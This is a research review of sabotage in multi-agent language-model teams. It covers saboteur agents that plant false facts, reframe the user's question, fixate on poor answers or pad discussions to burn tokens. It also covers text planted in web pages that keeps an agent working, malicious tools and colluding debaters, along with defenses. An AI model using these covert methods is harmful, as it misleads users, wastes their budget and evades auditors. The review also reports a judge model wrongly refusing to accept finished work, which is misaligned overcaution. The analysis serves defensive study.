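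Two measures reduced the effect for the GPT-5.4-nano teams without removing it. A more selective memory system lowered the attacks' success rates to between 22 and 40 percent, largely because it retrieved the false record less often. An auditing model that read the transcripts afterwards flagged some of the attacks. Counting the flagged attacks as failures lowers the success rate from 32.5 to 15.7 percent on MMLU-Pro but only from 79.1 to 67.2 percent on MedMCQA, where the auditor would have needed medical knowledge to notice the attack.

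The saboteur knew the order of the tasks and which later question it wanted to spoil, advantages it might lack elsewhere. All the questions were multiple-choice, and Ahn and Chang ran each condition once. Their simpler memory stored a conversation only if the team's answer matched the answer key, which a working team would not have. Even this strict rule let the false claims through, because agents can write false statements in a conversation that ends in a correct answer.

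### Answering a different question

Reframing can change the question a team answers without altering any facts. Xie and colleagues call the original question Q and the changed one Q′. The saboteur never rejects Q, but it adds a priority, suggests a reading of the request or brings up a related matter, and the team's attention gradually shifts to Q′. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, and the final answer may be a good answer to Q′.

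In one example, a user asks for a solution to a coding problem, and the team is close to a valid one. The saboteur then proposes a subtask that the user did not request, presenting it as relevant. The next agents approve the subtask and build on it, and the team gives the user a finished program that has nothing to do with the request.

Suppose, for example, that the user wants a program that finds duplicate customers in a list. One agent correctly points out that misspelled names will hide some duplicates, and another reasonably proposes cleaning up the names first. The team discusses accents, initials and double surnames, then writes and tests a careful program that corrects names. The team never gets back to finding duplicates. Either a saboteur or a conscientious colleague could have started this with a single remark.

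Researchers call an unintentional shift of this kind goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task through actions that may each seem reasonable. In a team, an agent drifts when it puts its own role's objective ahead of the task the role serves.

Research on goal drift suggests why honest agents would follow a saboteur's lead. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in a simulated stock-trading job. Most kept to their assigned goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers had them continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. An honest agent that joins a reframed discussion is in a similar position because it inherits several turns of competent work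 on the wrong question.

The content of the conversation seems to matter more than its length. In an experiment from *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, agents drifted less after long, meaningless filler than after a history of exchanges with a repetitive pattern. If that holds in teams, a saboteur would need its colleagues to get used to working on something else, but it would not have to wait for them to forget the request. Neither study included a saboteur or a team in discussion, so this explanation of reframing is likely but has not been measured.

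On HumanEval, reframing did the most damage of the four methods in all three team structures that Xie and colleagues tested, and it did more harm as they added agents. A HumanEval problem defines exactly what the program must do, so even a small change to the question can produce a program that fails.

### Checking the facts and checking the question

The two methods call for different checks. An agent can test a false fact by looking up a library or running the code. Those checks can miss a shifted question, because everything the team wrote may be true and the program may run perfectly. To detect the shift, the agent has to compare the question the team answered with the user's request.

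| Check | Invented library | Unrequested subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each library in a public registry | Catches it if nobody has registered the name | Misses it |
| Run the program | Usually catches it | Misses it if the program works |
| Run tests based on the user's request | Usually catches it | Catches it |
| Read the result next to the request | Usually misses it | Catches it |

Tests are the only check in the table that deals with both false facts and a shifted question, and how well they work depends on who writes them and when. If the team writes its tests after the question has shifted, the tests will confirm that it solved the shifted question, Q′.

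Looking up a library is easy, but the result can be misleading. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, checked package names from nearly 200,000 responses by five recent models against the live registries for two programming languages. An earlier version of the study used old package lists and overstated the number of invented packages, because it counted packages that appeared after the lists were made and real packages that have a different name in code. A team that checks hastily could accuse an honest agent for the same reasons.

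A lookup can also let a bad package through. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the package names small models invented already existed in Python's public registry, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Churilov found that only about 1 percent of invented names gained a package within six months, but counted a name as invented only if no package existed when the model wrote it. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages that the registries had removed. The check therefore has to establish whether a library exists, who published it and what it does.

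An invented library is weak evidence that the agent proposing it is a saboteur. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages mentioned by the models in Churilov's study did not exist, with no sabotage involved. Invented industry norms are harder to catch, because no registry lists an industry's best practices. A team could require a source for any claim about such norms and have another agent open the source.

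The best reviewer for catching reframing is probably one that has read the request and the result but not the discussion, because an agent that followed the discussion may also have accepted the new question. The reviewer also needs the current version of the request, since users change their minds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws instructions. As the amount of outdated information grew, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384. On one set of tasks, keeping an explicit record of the current request raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Even when the researchers supplied a correct record, the models did worse than when they received the final request in a single message.

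A reviewer who compared the result with the user's first message would therefore raise false alarms whenever the user had changed the request, while one who accepted the latest version in the conversation would miss any change a saboteur had made. The reviewer needs to know who made each change. An agent may have good reasons to suggest a different question, but the team should keep working on the current one until the user agrees.

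## Slowing the work without spoiling the answer

In execution delay, the saboteur poses as the careful member of the team. It raises side issues, discusses them at length and asks for another check before anyone commits to an answer. It doesn't have to defend a wrong answer or hide a false fact. The team does more work and reaches about the same result. Comparing that result with the user's request can expose reframing, but here a reviewer would find nothing wrong.

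Xie and colleagues call the normal cost of a task C and the cost with the saboteur present C'. Cost can mean time, tokens or computing steps. The attack succeeds when

C' ≫ C and O ≈ O*,

where O is the team's answer, O* is again the best one possible, and ≫ means "much greater than". They set no threshold for how much greater the cost has to be.

In the paper's example, the saboteur keeps adding redundant concerns and alternative views to a discussion. Each message looks helpful, and none contains a factual error. The user eventually notices that the tokens are running out without satisfactory progress. The example is slightly awkward because a user in that position has not received anything close to O*, so enough delay also harms the answer.

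Needless checks are also hard to identify. Testing a program against unusual dates may waste tokens if the program sorts recipes, but may be sensible if it calculates interest on loans. An honest agent would have to know how much harm an error would do before it could object to a check.

### The wartime manual

People have long used this method on one another. The *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), from the Office of Strategic Services, the United States' wartime intelligence service, collected ways for ordinary citizens in enemy territory to hinder the war effort there. Most of its suggestions concern physical damage, such as letting tools grow dull or putting grit in lubricating oil, but a few pages near the end deal with meetings and offices. Saboteurs at a meeting were to refer matters to large committees, bring up irrelevant issues, haggle over wording, reopen decisions from the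 last meeting and urge everyone to avoid haste. Managers were to require three people to approve things that one person could approve, and to hold conferences when there was more critical work to do.

The reasoning behind this advice applies to agents too. Accidents, delays and obstruction happen in any workplace, so the saboteur only has to cause somewhat more of them. In *Killer Apps*, Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024) applied the manual to language models and warned that the resulting slowdown would be hard to tell from ordinary disorganization.

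The wartime saboteur, however, wanted output to be late or missing and did not need the factory's products to stay good. The Office of Strategic Services also expected each act to do little damage and relied on thousands of people committing them. A company could multiply a small effect in the same way by planting a token-burning role in its own multi-agent service. A single set of instructions would put the saboteur in every customer's team, so even a modest surcharge would be worth having.

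### What one slow colleague costs

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, an honest decentralized team used about 6,500 tokens per MMLU question, while a team with a delaying saboteur used about 10,900. The table gives the extra tokens for every benchmark and team structure, with the percentage increase over the honest team in brackets.

| Benchmark | Decentralized | Centralized | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
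| MMLU | 4,438 (68%) | 589 (33%) | 522 (53%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 4,561 (55%) | 647 (30%) | 512 (37%) |
| GSM8K | 3,380 (52%) | 492 (30%) | 502 (53%) |
| Arithmetic | 3,472 (65%) | 517 (35%) | 495 (62%) |
| HumanEval | 2,641 (45%) | 497 (15%) | 518 (30%) |
| Biographies | 2,943 (53%) | 616 (21%) | 776 (83%) |

Delay increased token use by 45 to 68 percent in decentralized teams, 15 to 35 percent in centralized teams and 30 to 83 percent in layered ones. In all 18 combinations, it raised token use more than any of the other three methods, whose effects ranged from a 15 percent fall to a 26 percent rise. But no team's token use doubled, so the attack seems to fall short of the formal aim of C' ≫ C. It does meet the looser standard in the same paper's threat model, which requires only higher resource use.

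The teams' procedures may explain why saboteurs caused only limited extra work. In the coding version, each agent in the layered team speaks once, and the centralized team follows five fixed steps, so a saboteur cannot get another round of checking by asking for one. It can write a longer message, and perhaps draw longer replies, but the work still ends after the last step. The researchers seem to have fixed the number of rounds in decentralized discussions as well, since they varied it from one to four in a separate test. If so, the experiments mostly measured wordiness and provide little evidence about a saboteur that can postpone the end of the work.

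The extra tokens fit this explanation. In centralized and layered teams, the saboteur added between about 490 and 650 tokens in 11 of 12 cases, almost regardless of the task. The percentages vary mainly because honest conversations differ in length. Arithmetic, which had the shortest honest conversations in all three structures, shows some of the largest percentage increases. In centralized and layered teams, HumanEval had the longest conversations and the smallest percentage increases. The percentages therefore don't show that arithmetic is especially easy to delay.

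Token use rose far more in decentralized teams, probably because the saboteur spoke more than once and its peers responded to what it wrote. If the count includes the text that agents read, a long message would also add to it each time another agent reread the discussion.

Accuracy changed little, falling by less than one point on average. It fell in 11 of the 18 combinations, rose in six and stayed the same in one, and the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise. With 100 questions per condition, most of these changes are probably noise. HumanEval may be an exception, because accuracy fell in all three structures, by 7, 2 and 3 points. Long discussions of side issues may have led some teams to submit worse programs, but the sample is too small to be confident.

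Of the four methods, delay did the least damage to answers and was the hardest to detect. On MMLU questions, a delaying saboteur raised a layered team's use from about 980 tokens per question to about 1,500. An honest decentralized team used 6,500 and answered 85 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for an honest layered team. A customer would have saved much more money on these questions by switching from a decentralized to a layered team than by removing the saboteur.

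### Persuading an agent that it has not finished

Unlike those fixed teams, many agents decide for themselves when to stop. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker interferes with that decision. The agent works alone, and the attacker plants text in something it will read, such as a web page. The text suggests that the task is still incomplete, so the agent keeps working after it could have answered.

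The researchers tried ten strategies on agents running eight models. In one, the agent received a coverage score that was always too low. In another, it received a claim that the system required more verification, and in a third, it received praise for its progress and encouragement to continue. They ran each strategy five times on each of 60 tasks, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They simulated the agent's tools so that broken web pages and similar accidents would not affect the number of steps.

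On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps as they did without the planted text. The average for each model ranged from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o-mini. Praise was the most effective strategy overall, at 2.71 times. Two strategies, based on endless subdivision and circular requirements, made Kimi-K2-Thinking finish slightly sooner than usual. When an automated attacker adapted the text to each model and task, the average rose to 3.57 times, with a maximum of 25.

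Xie and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Its steps more than tripled when it could choose to continue, while their teams' token use never doubled. The measures, attacks and tasks all differed, but the comparison makes it more plausible that fixed procedures protected those teams.

One case closely resembles execution delay. GPT-4o had to find which two member countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have the capitals farthest apart, a task that normally took it six steps. When the adapted text divided the question into phases and called for repeated verification, the agent took 24 steps, going from one website to another in search of a table of distances. It still answered Indonesia and the Philippines, as it had under a weaker attack. Xu and colleagues measured steps and tokens across their experiments but not accuracy, so their averages cannot show how often a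 delayed agent still gives an equally good answer.

When the strategy was to claim a system requirement, agents took 3.58 times as many steps on technology tasks but only 1.68 times as many on mathematics tasks. With praise, they took 3.71 times as many on history tasks. Xu and colleagues conclude that agents are more vulnerable to delay on open-ended tasks with unclear endings than on tasks where they can verify objectively that they have finished.

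"Open-ended" here describes tasks where an agent cannot easily tell that its answer is right. All 60 tasks come from *GAIA* (2023), a benchmark for AI assistants in which every question has only one correct answer, usually a few words or a number. An agent that has solved an equation can check the solution by putting it back in, but one that has found a minister's name in an old newspaper can always look for another newspaper to confirm it. Hussain and Nielbo found a similar divide when they tested conformity, with models giving in most often on answers they could not work out for themselves.

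Science does not fit the pattern neatly. Scientific research is one of the paper's examples of open-ended work that is easy to delay, yet praise had only a 1.68-fold effect on science tasks, far below its effect on history. The paper's explanation is that empirical facts keep the agent from drifting. That may be right, but historical questions also involve facts. General knowledge was comparatively resistant too, although looking up a fact does not prove an answer the way mathematics can.

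The evidence for any one subject is limited because each of the seven subjects has only eight to ten tasks. The contrasts above are also among the most striking in a grid of ten strategies by seven subjects, and some extremes in a grid that size will be due to chance. The difference between mathematics and history has a sensible explanation and is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Unlike a document, a saboteur in a conversation can also answer objections and notice that the agent is about to stop. On the other hand, a lone agent has nobody to tell it that the job is done, while in a team, two honest agents could outvote the colleague who wants another check. Xu and colleagues did not test teams, so it is unknown which of these differences matters more.

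### A test for being finished

A saboteur can delay a team only while its members disagree about whether the work is complete. If the user supplies tests for a program and the program passes them, the team can submit it without settling every concern the saboteur has raised. But passing the tests has to end the task. If the team treats the results as more evidence to discuss, the saboteur can ask for more tests.

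Most working systems lack such a rule. They usually let the model judge its own progress, or treat the task as finished when the model writes a final answer or stops calling tools, according to Xu and colleagues. Outside checks, such as tests or human approval, are more robust but suit only some tasks.

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) built a check for tasks that involve looking up and combining data. Someone other than the agent lists in advance the items the answer must contain and the evidence each one needs. To finish, the agent submits every item with the tool result that supports it. An ordinary program then checks that the evidence exists and concerns the right subject and date, and recalculates any figure the agent derived. If anything fails, the agent receives the reason and continues; otherwise, the task is complete.

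The experiment mainly aimed to prevent agents from stopping too early, but it also included finished tasks, which are directly relevant to delay. A language model that read the full record and judged whether the work was complete failed to accept finished work in 21 of 66 runs, while Liu's check accepted it every time. No saboteur was involved, so the model's own caution was enough to prolong almost a third of the runs on finished tasks. On unfinished tasks, the same model let the agent stop too early in 18 of 66 runs, and Liu's check in none.

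The check would help against a saboteur because a concern not on the list cannot hold up the answer. A saboteur who helped write the list could still do harm, so the user or the system's designer should settle the requirements before the discussion starts. The team would also need to run the check whenever a draft changes, because Liu's program examines only submitted answers, and a saboteur could keep the team from submitting one.

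Liu's checking method used 4,653 more tokens per run than an existing control program, slightly more than the saboteur added in any of the teams in the table above. Some of those extra tokens went to useful work, since the older program often stopped before the task was done. The tasks were also artificial and had answers that a program could calculate. No comparable check exists for a biography. A user could give the team a stopping point by requiring certain dates, a minimum number of sources and a maximum length, but a dull biography could meet all those requirements.

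Designers can add cruder limits for work that has no clear end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a maximum number of steps, typically 20 to 50, a budget, and a rule that halts an agent when its recent steps have changed nothing. To catch a saboteur that is stalling, that rule should compare successive drafts of the answer rather than messages, because the saboteur can always find something new to mention.

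### When a correct answer costs too much

A benchmark scores an answer no matter how long it took. Outside the laboratory, a team usually has a limited budget, so delay can reduce the number of correct answers without making any single answer worse. Suppose a customer buys a million tokens for MMLU questions. At the rates Xie and colleagues measured, an honest decentralized team would get through about 153 questions and answer 130 correctly. A team with a delaying saboteur would get through only 91 and answer about 76 correctly. Its accuracy would be two points lower, but the customer would receive over 40 percent fewer correct answers.

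A limit on each task can be harsher. In the list from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, only a verified result counts as success, so an agent that reaches its step limit has failed. With a limit of 20 steps, the agent that took 24 to compare Asian capitals would have been stopped before it answered a question that normally takes six.

A deadline has the same effect. If a team spends an afternoon debating how to repair a website that is down, the customers will have gone elsewhere by the time it is fixed, even if the repair is perfect. A user may also lose patience and cancel the task, as the user in the example above might well have done. Comparing O with O* would not reveal any of these losses, and the experiments described here did not measure deadlines or cancellations.

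Delay can also harm people who have nothing to do with the task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker that controls one of an agent's tools. Across six models and two benchmarks, a malicious tool increased the agent's output by between 65 and 658 times. Unrelated work running on the same machines slowed by about half. These figures satisfy C' ≫ C, but a tool has an advantage over a talkative teammate, because the agent cannot finish without the tool's result.

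How often the answers stayed correct depended on the model. With Llama 3.3 on one benchmark, the attack raised the cost and still left a correct answer in 96 percent of cases, compared with a normal success rate of 98 percent. For some other models, the gap was more than ten percentage points. These gaps somewhat overstate the damage to accuracy, because the attack's success rate excludes runs in which the agent answered correctly but the cost didn't rise.

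In Zhou and colleagues' tests, limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the largest bills, but the attack generally used up whatever the limits still allowed. A tight limit may also cut off honest work that is difficult.

A limit does less damage if the system keeps the best answer so far and returns it when time runs out. In another case from Xu and colleagues, the agent had to look up how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977. It found a figure, 595, within two steps, then spent seven more rechecking individual games before giving the same figure as its answer. A system that had saved the early answer could have stopped the agent at any point after it found the figure and returned the same result.

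## Which tasks suffered most in experiments

Two of the main experiments on sabotaged teams lead to opposite conclusions about which tasks suffer most. Xie and colleagues conclude that open-ended writing loses the most accuracy, citing Biographies and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that objective tasks lose the most, but their main example is also HumanEval. Both studies found that a saboteur does a lot of damage on HumanEval, but they classify it differently, so the evidence for either general claim has to come from their other tasks.

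### Code, mathematics, translation and judging

Huang and colleagues tested six existing multi-agent systems, most with two to five agents. All six wrote code, and the researchers adapted four of them to mathematics, translation and text evaluation as well. In text evaluation, the team of agents compares two chatbot replies and decides which is better or whether they tie. The researchers classed code and mathematics as relatively objective tasks, and translation and text evaluation as subjective ones.

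In each run, the researchers sabotaged one agent that did the main work, such as the coder, in one of two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite the agent's role description so that it keeps doing its job but slips in errors that the other agents are unlikely to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged but alters its messages before the other agents receive them. In the main experiments, it altered every message, putting errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. The researchers ran the teams on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

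| Task | GPT-3.5, rewritten role | GPT-3.5, altered messages | GPT-4o, rewritten role | GPT-4o, altered messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.9 | 25.6 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Mathematics | 10.6 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Text evaluation | 3.2 | 3.6 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Translation | 4.0 | 2.2 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

*Drop in the team's score, in points out of 100.*

Code is clearly the most fragile of the four tasks. The comparison is slightly unfair because the code average includes two systems that did only code, and both were easy to damage. But Huang and colleagues also give code scores for each system with GPT-3.5 and altered messages. Under that attack, the four systems that did every task still lost 22.0 points on code, more than four times their loss on mathematics.

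The order of the other three tasks is much less certain. An agent with a rewritten role is the closest thing in the study to a saboteur, and GPT-4o followed such roles better than GPT-3.5 did. With GPT-4o and rewritten roles, mathematics, text evaluation and translation each lost between 12 and 14 points. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, since the study used only 50 mathematics questions and 80 pairs of replies. Translation has the lowest average loss mainly because altered messages hardly affected it.

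The scores also measure different things. A program either works or fails. BLEURT, the software that scored the translations, rates how close each one is to a reference version, so a sentence with one badly wrong word can still get most of the score. In text evaluation, the honest GPT-3.5 teams had little accuracy to lose, because they matched the human verdict only 46 percent of the time and guessing would have matched it a third of the time.

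Huang and colleagues also tried both techniques on a GPT-3.5 agent working alone, which roughly shows how much harm each attack did without colleagues to correct it. A rewritten role cut the lone agent's code score from 58.4 to 3.9 but left its translation score unchanged at 68.4. Either the agent failed to spoil its translations or BLEURT missed the damage. The small loss among translation teams under that attack is therefore poor evidence that honest translators resist sabotage.

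Dividing a team's loss by the lone agent's loss gives a rough measure of how much damage got past the honest members. On mathematics it was 66 percent with a rewritten role and 82 percent with altered messages. On code it was 36 and 59 percent, and on text evaluation 14 and 41 percent. By this measure, the teams were worst at repairing mathematics, and code lost the most points because the attacks did so much damage before any repair. Both objective tasks, mathematics and code, still did worse than text evaluation. The mathematics figures are uncertain, though, because altered messages lowered the lone agent's score by only three questions out of 50.

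Altering an agent's messages sometimes improved the team's score. This happened in ten combinations of system, model and task, eight of them in translation or text evaluation. These gains lower the average loss for the subjective tasks. In one coding example, another agent noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, and the team fixed an older mistake at the same time.

### Six benchmarks under three attacks

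Xie and colleagues tested more tasks and compared specific methods of sabotage. The table gives their accuracy figures for honest teams and for the three methods meant to spoil the answer. It omits execution delay, which increases token use rather than lowering accuracy. Judging by the LoopTrap experiments, the ranking of tasks from most to least affected is also different for delay.

| Team and method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Arithmetic | HumanEval | Biographies |
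|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralized**, honest | 85 | 58 | 96 | 62 | 84 | 70 |
| Suboptimal fixation | 73 | 46 | 85 | 57 | 74 | 68 |
| Fake injection | 76 | 51 | 67 | 48 | 55 | 45 |
| Reframing | 79 | 50 | 89 | 55 | 51 | 61 |
| **Centralized**, honest | 76 | 57 | 93 | 63 | 72 | 63 |
| Suboptimal fixation | 62 | 43 | 82 | 56 | 67 | 60 |
| Fake injection | 70 | 51 | 84 | 50 | 61 | 52 |
| Reframing | 68 | 52 | 87 | 58 | 56 | 60 |
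| **Layered**, honest | 84 | 66 | 94 | 71 | 76 | 64 |
| Suboptimal fixation | 72 | 50 | 87 | 63 | 72 | 59 |
| Fake injection | 76 | 57 | 73 | 57 | 66 | 53 |
| Reframing | 79 | 52 | 69 | 65 | 62 | 60 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

In decentralized teams, fake injection lowered scores on HumanEval from 84 to 55 percent and on Biographies from 70 to 45. Xie and colleagues cite these drops to support their claim about open-ended tasks, but the same attack lowered scores on GSM8K, a single-answer task, from 96 to 67 percent, the same 29-point loss as on HumanEval.

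The paper does not report an average drop for each task, but averaging its results over three structures and three methods gives drops of 14.7 points for HumanEval, 14.0 for GSM8K, 10.1 for MMLU-Pro, 8.9 for MMLU, 8.8 for Arithmetic and 8.1 for Biographies. Biographies, the most open-ended task, had the smallest drop, while the drop for GSM8K, a single-answer task, was nearly as large as HumanEval's.

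The claim fits decentralized teams best. In those teams, Biographies lost 12.0 points on average and each of the multiple-choice benchmarks lost 9.0, although GSM8K lost 15.7. In centralized and layered teams, Biographies had the smallest average loss of all six benchmarks, at 5.7 and 6.7 points. HumanEval had the largest average loss in decentralized and centralized teams, but in layered teams it lost 9.3 points, about half as much as GSM8K. Xie and colleagues write that layered teams kept high accuracy on GSM8K under every attack, but in their results it fell from 94 to 73 percent under fake injection and to 69 percent under reframing.

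Measuring the losses as a share of the honest score changes the order again. HumanEval teams lost 19 percent of the answers they would otherwise have got right, MMLU-Pro teams 17 percent and GSM8K teams 15 percent. Arithmetic followed with 13 percent, Biographies with 12 and MMLU with 11. HumanEval is first and Biographies near the bottom by either measure, but MMLU-Pro overtakes GSM8K because its teams had fewer correct answers to lose.

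### Which method works on which task

Each method did most of its damage on particular tasks, and those tasks differed between methods. This pattern is stronger than the one visible in the averages.

| Benchmark | Suboptimal fixation | Fake injection | Reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.0 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 9.7 | 19.7 | 12.7 |
| Arithmetic | 6.7 | 13.7 | 6.0 |
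| HumanEval | 6.3 | 16.7 | 21.0 |
| Biographies | 3.3 | 15.7 | 5.3 |

*Accuracy drop in percentage points, averaged over the three team structures.*

Suboptimal fixation lowered scores by 13 to 14 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks but by only 3 on Biographies. Fake injection, by contrast, lowered scores by 14 to 20 points when the team had to generate the answer and by 7 to 8 when it chose from a list. Reframing lowered scores by 21 points on HumanEval and by much less on most of the other benchmarks. Its average effect on GSM8K came mainly from layered teams, whose scores fell 25 points, while scores in the other two structures fell only 6 or 7.

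Fake injection did about as much harm to arithmetic as to biographies, and none of the three columns divides neatly into single-answer and open-ended tasks. Whether the team chose or generated its answer better predicts the damage from fake injection. It poorly predicts the damage from reframing, which barely affected biographies even though the team generated those too.

The low average for Biographies depends on giving all three methods equal weight. A saboteur that knew the team was writing a biography would have no reason to use suboptimal fixation. If the saboteur used whichever method worked best on each task and team, the average losses would be 21.7 points on GSM8K, 21.0 on HumanEval, 15.7 on Biographies, 14.0 on MMLU-Pro, 13.7 on Arithmetic and 12.7 on MMLU. These figures are somewhat too high, because the largest of three noisy results is likely to be inflated by chance. Still,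 Biographies moves from last place to third, above both multiple-choice benchmarks, so open-ended writing is neither safe nor the most vulnerable kind of task.

Accuracy may also miss some of the harm to biographies, because a saboteur could get a scientist's most interesting work left out without adding a false statement. Without a scoring rule, it is unclear whether such an omission would lower the score. Xie and colleagues report error margins of about 2 points for Biographies and more than 4 for Arithmetic at similar accuracy. The smaller margin suggests that biographies were scored with partial credit rather than as pass or fail.

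Each score is based on only 100 questions, so the difference between two mid-range scores has a standard error of about 7 points, and a single drop of 5 or 6 points is weak evidence of sabotage damage. If the honest and sabotaged teams answered the same questions, the uncertainty is smaller, but calculating it requires question-by-question answers, which the results do not include.

Each entry in the table of methods has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between 21 points for reframing on HumanEval and 5 on Biographies is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall averages have smaller errors, up to about 3 points. The gap of nearly 7 points between the averages for HumanEval and Biographies suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The four benchmarks from MMLU-Pro down to Biographies are only two points apart, so their order isn't meaningful. Every team ran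 on GPT-4o-mini, and another model could be weak in different subjects.

### Is a program an open-ended answer?

HumanEval is the main evidence for both general claims, so its classification affects the conclusion more than any other benchmark's. Xie and colleagues' label fits the number of programs that would be acceptable, while Huang and colleagues classify tasks by how rigorously someone can judge the result. Both labels are reasonable, because a HumanEval problem has many acceptable answers, like a biography, but is scored as strictly as a calculation.

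Huang and colleagues call text evaluation subjective because people can disagree about which of two replies is better. But the team of agents picks one of three verdicts and scores only if its verdict matches the human one, so the task has the form of a multiple-choice question with an answer key.

Sorting the same results in different ways shows how much depends on these choices.

| Study and classification | Average drop, open-ended or subjective | Average drop, single-answer or objective |
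|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, HumanEval as open-ended | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, HumanEval as objective | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, their own labels | 5.1 | 16.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, sorted by number of acceptable outputs | 13.6 | 7.7 |

*Points out of 100, with equal weight for each task.*

In the last row, code and translation count as open-ended, and mathematics and text evaluation as single-answer. Classified this way, the results of Huang and colleagues support the claim they seemed to contradict. Counting HumanEval as open-ended has the opposite effect on the results of Xie and colleagues. Even under Xie and colleagues' own classification, open-ended tasks lost only one point more than other tasks.

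Without HumanEval, both studies suggest that objective tasks suffer more damage. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, Biographies lost 8.1 points, while the four single-answer benchmarks lost 10.4 on average. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, mathematics lost 9.9 points and the two subjective tasks lost about 5. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because each side has only one to four benchmarks.

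Xie and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that the most vulnerable tasks are open-ended or "semantically fragile," meaning that a correct answer depends on shared understanding or precise framing. This broader version fits their results better, since a small misreading of a GSM8K word problem changes the number the team calculates. But "semantically fragile" is so broad that it would be hard to name in advance a task it excludes.

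Most programming outside benchmarks is also harder to mark as simply right or wrong than HumanEval's problems. Huang and colleagues asked a team of two GPT-3.5 agents to build the video game Snake, and the honest team produced a playable version. When they rewrote one agent's role to make it sabotage the work, the game still started, but the snake moved too fast to control and the left arrow key could send it upward. A strict test would fail this program, while a reviewer who gave marks for each working feature might give it a moderate score. Studies using these two methods could therefore report very different amounts of damage from the same sabotage.

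### The same benchmarks in a wider experiment

A third study, *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), uses several of the same benchmarks. It combined five versions of a small Qwen model, each trained for a different subject, with a malicious sixth. The researchers made the sixth model malicious in four ways: giving it harmful instructions, altering its internal activity as it ran, training it on bad answers, and rewarding it for bad answers. The models worked together through debate and written feedback, but also without conversation, such as through a router that sends each question to one model.

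In the experiments, performance fell most on safety and reasoning tasks, by 7.9 and 7.1 percent, and only slightly on instruction following. These are relative losses, so a fall from 50 to 45 percent counts as 10 percent. The largest loss on any benchmark was 22 percent, on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should not carry out. Scores fell 11 percent on GSM8K and 9 percent on HumanEval.

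The ranking combines systems in which models work together in very different ways. Most of the loss on CocoNot comes from the routing systems, where the malicious model could answer without any other model reviewing its response. In the two systems where models read one another's text, performance fell most on HumanEval, by about 9 percentage points, followed by CocoNot with 6 and GSM8K with 4. It fell by less than 2 points on a version of MMLU.

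Those figures average over all four ways of making a malicious model. Xie and colleagues created their saboteur with instructions alone, and the *Among Us* results for that method look much like theirs. Scores fell 16 points on GSM8K, 13 on HumanEval and 4 on the multiple-choice MMLU. The first two were also the benchmarks that suffered most under Xie and colleagues' attacks. However, the GSM8K figure averages two very different results, a 28-point loss in the feedback system and a 4-point loss in debate.

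A task's subject did not reliably predict the damage. In the same two text-based systems, across all four kinds of malicious model, scores fell by 9 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but rose by 3 on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose by almost 10 points. Yang, Ding and colleagues added the malicious model without removing an honest one, so some teams may have benefited from an extra participant, even a malicious one.

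These results don't measure covert sabotage directly. Yang, Ding and colleagues define a malicious model as one built to give wrong, misleading or unsafe responses, and did not design it to hide. One of their instructions describes a model that is indifferent to other people's well-being and often causes harm. Other agents can more easily ignore a model that openly gives bad answers than one that argues carefully for them, so the study is better evidence of which tasks are vulnerable than of how much damage a hidden saboteur would do.

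The damage can differ greatly even between tasks of the same kind. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* compares debates on difficult mathematics and science problems, each with one correct answer that the agents must work out. The researchers counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on problems that every honest agent had solved at the start. With GPT-4.1 on the mathematics problems, replacing one honest agent with a saboteur running the same model raised this rate only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. On the science problems, it rose from 0.4 to 7.3 percent. With Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics, it rose from 13.6 to 30.8 percent.

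These increases probably understate the harm a little, because a sabotaged team had two honest agents to track and an honest team had three. They range from less than half a point to 17 points within a single task category, a spread as wide as most gaps between categories. Ko and colleagues' BBQ results varied similarly, depending on whether the question contained the information needed to answer it.

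### Newer models and tasks that involve acting

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and the size of the losses has changed since. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up debates among five agents, with a coordinator that gave the final answer. Three of the five colluded to promote the same wrong answer. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack made the team get wrong 28.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly without the attack (15 of 53). The figure was 6.9 percent with GPT-5 (4 of 58) and 3.3 percent with GPT-6 Astra (2 of 61).

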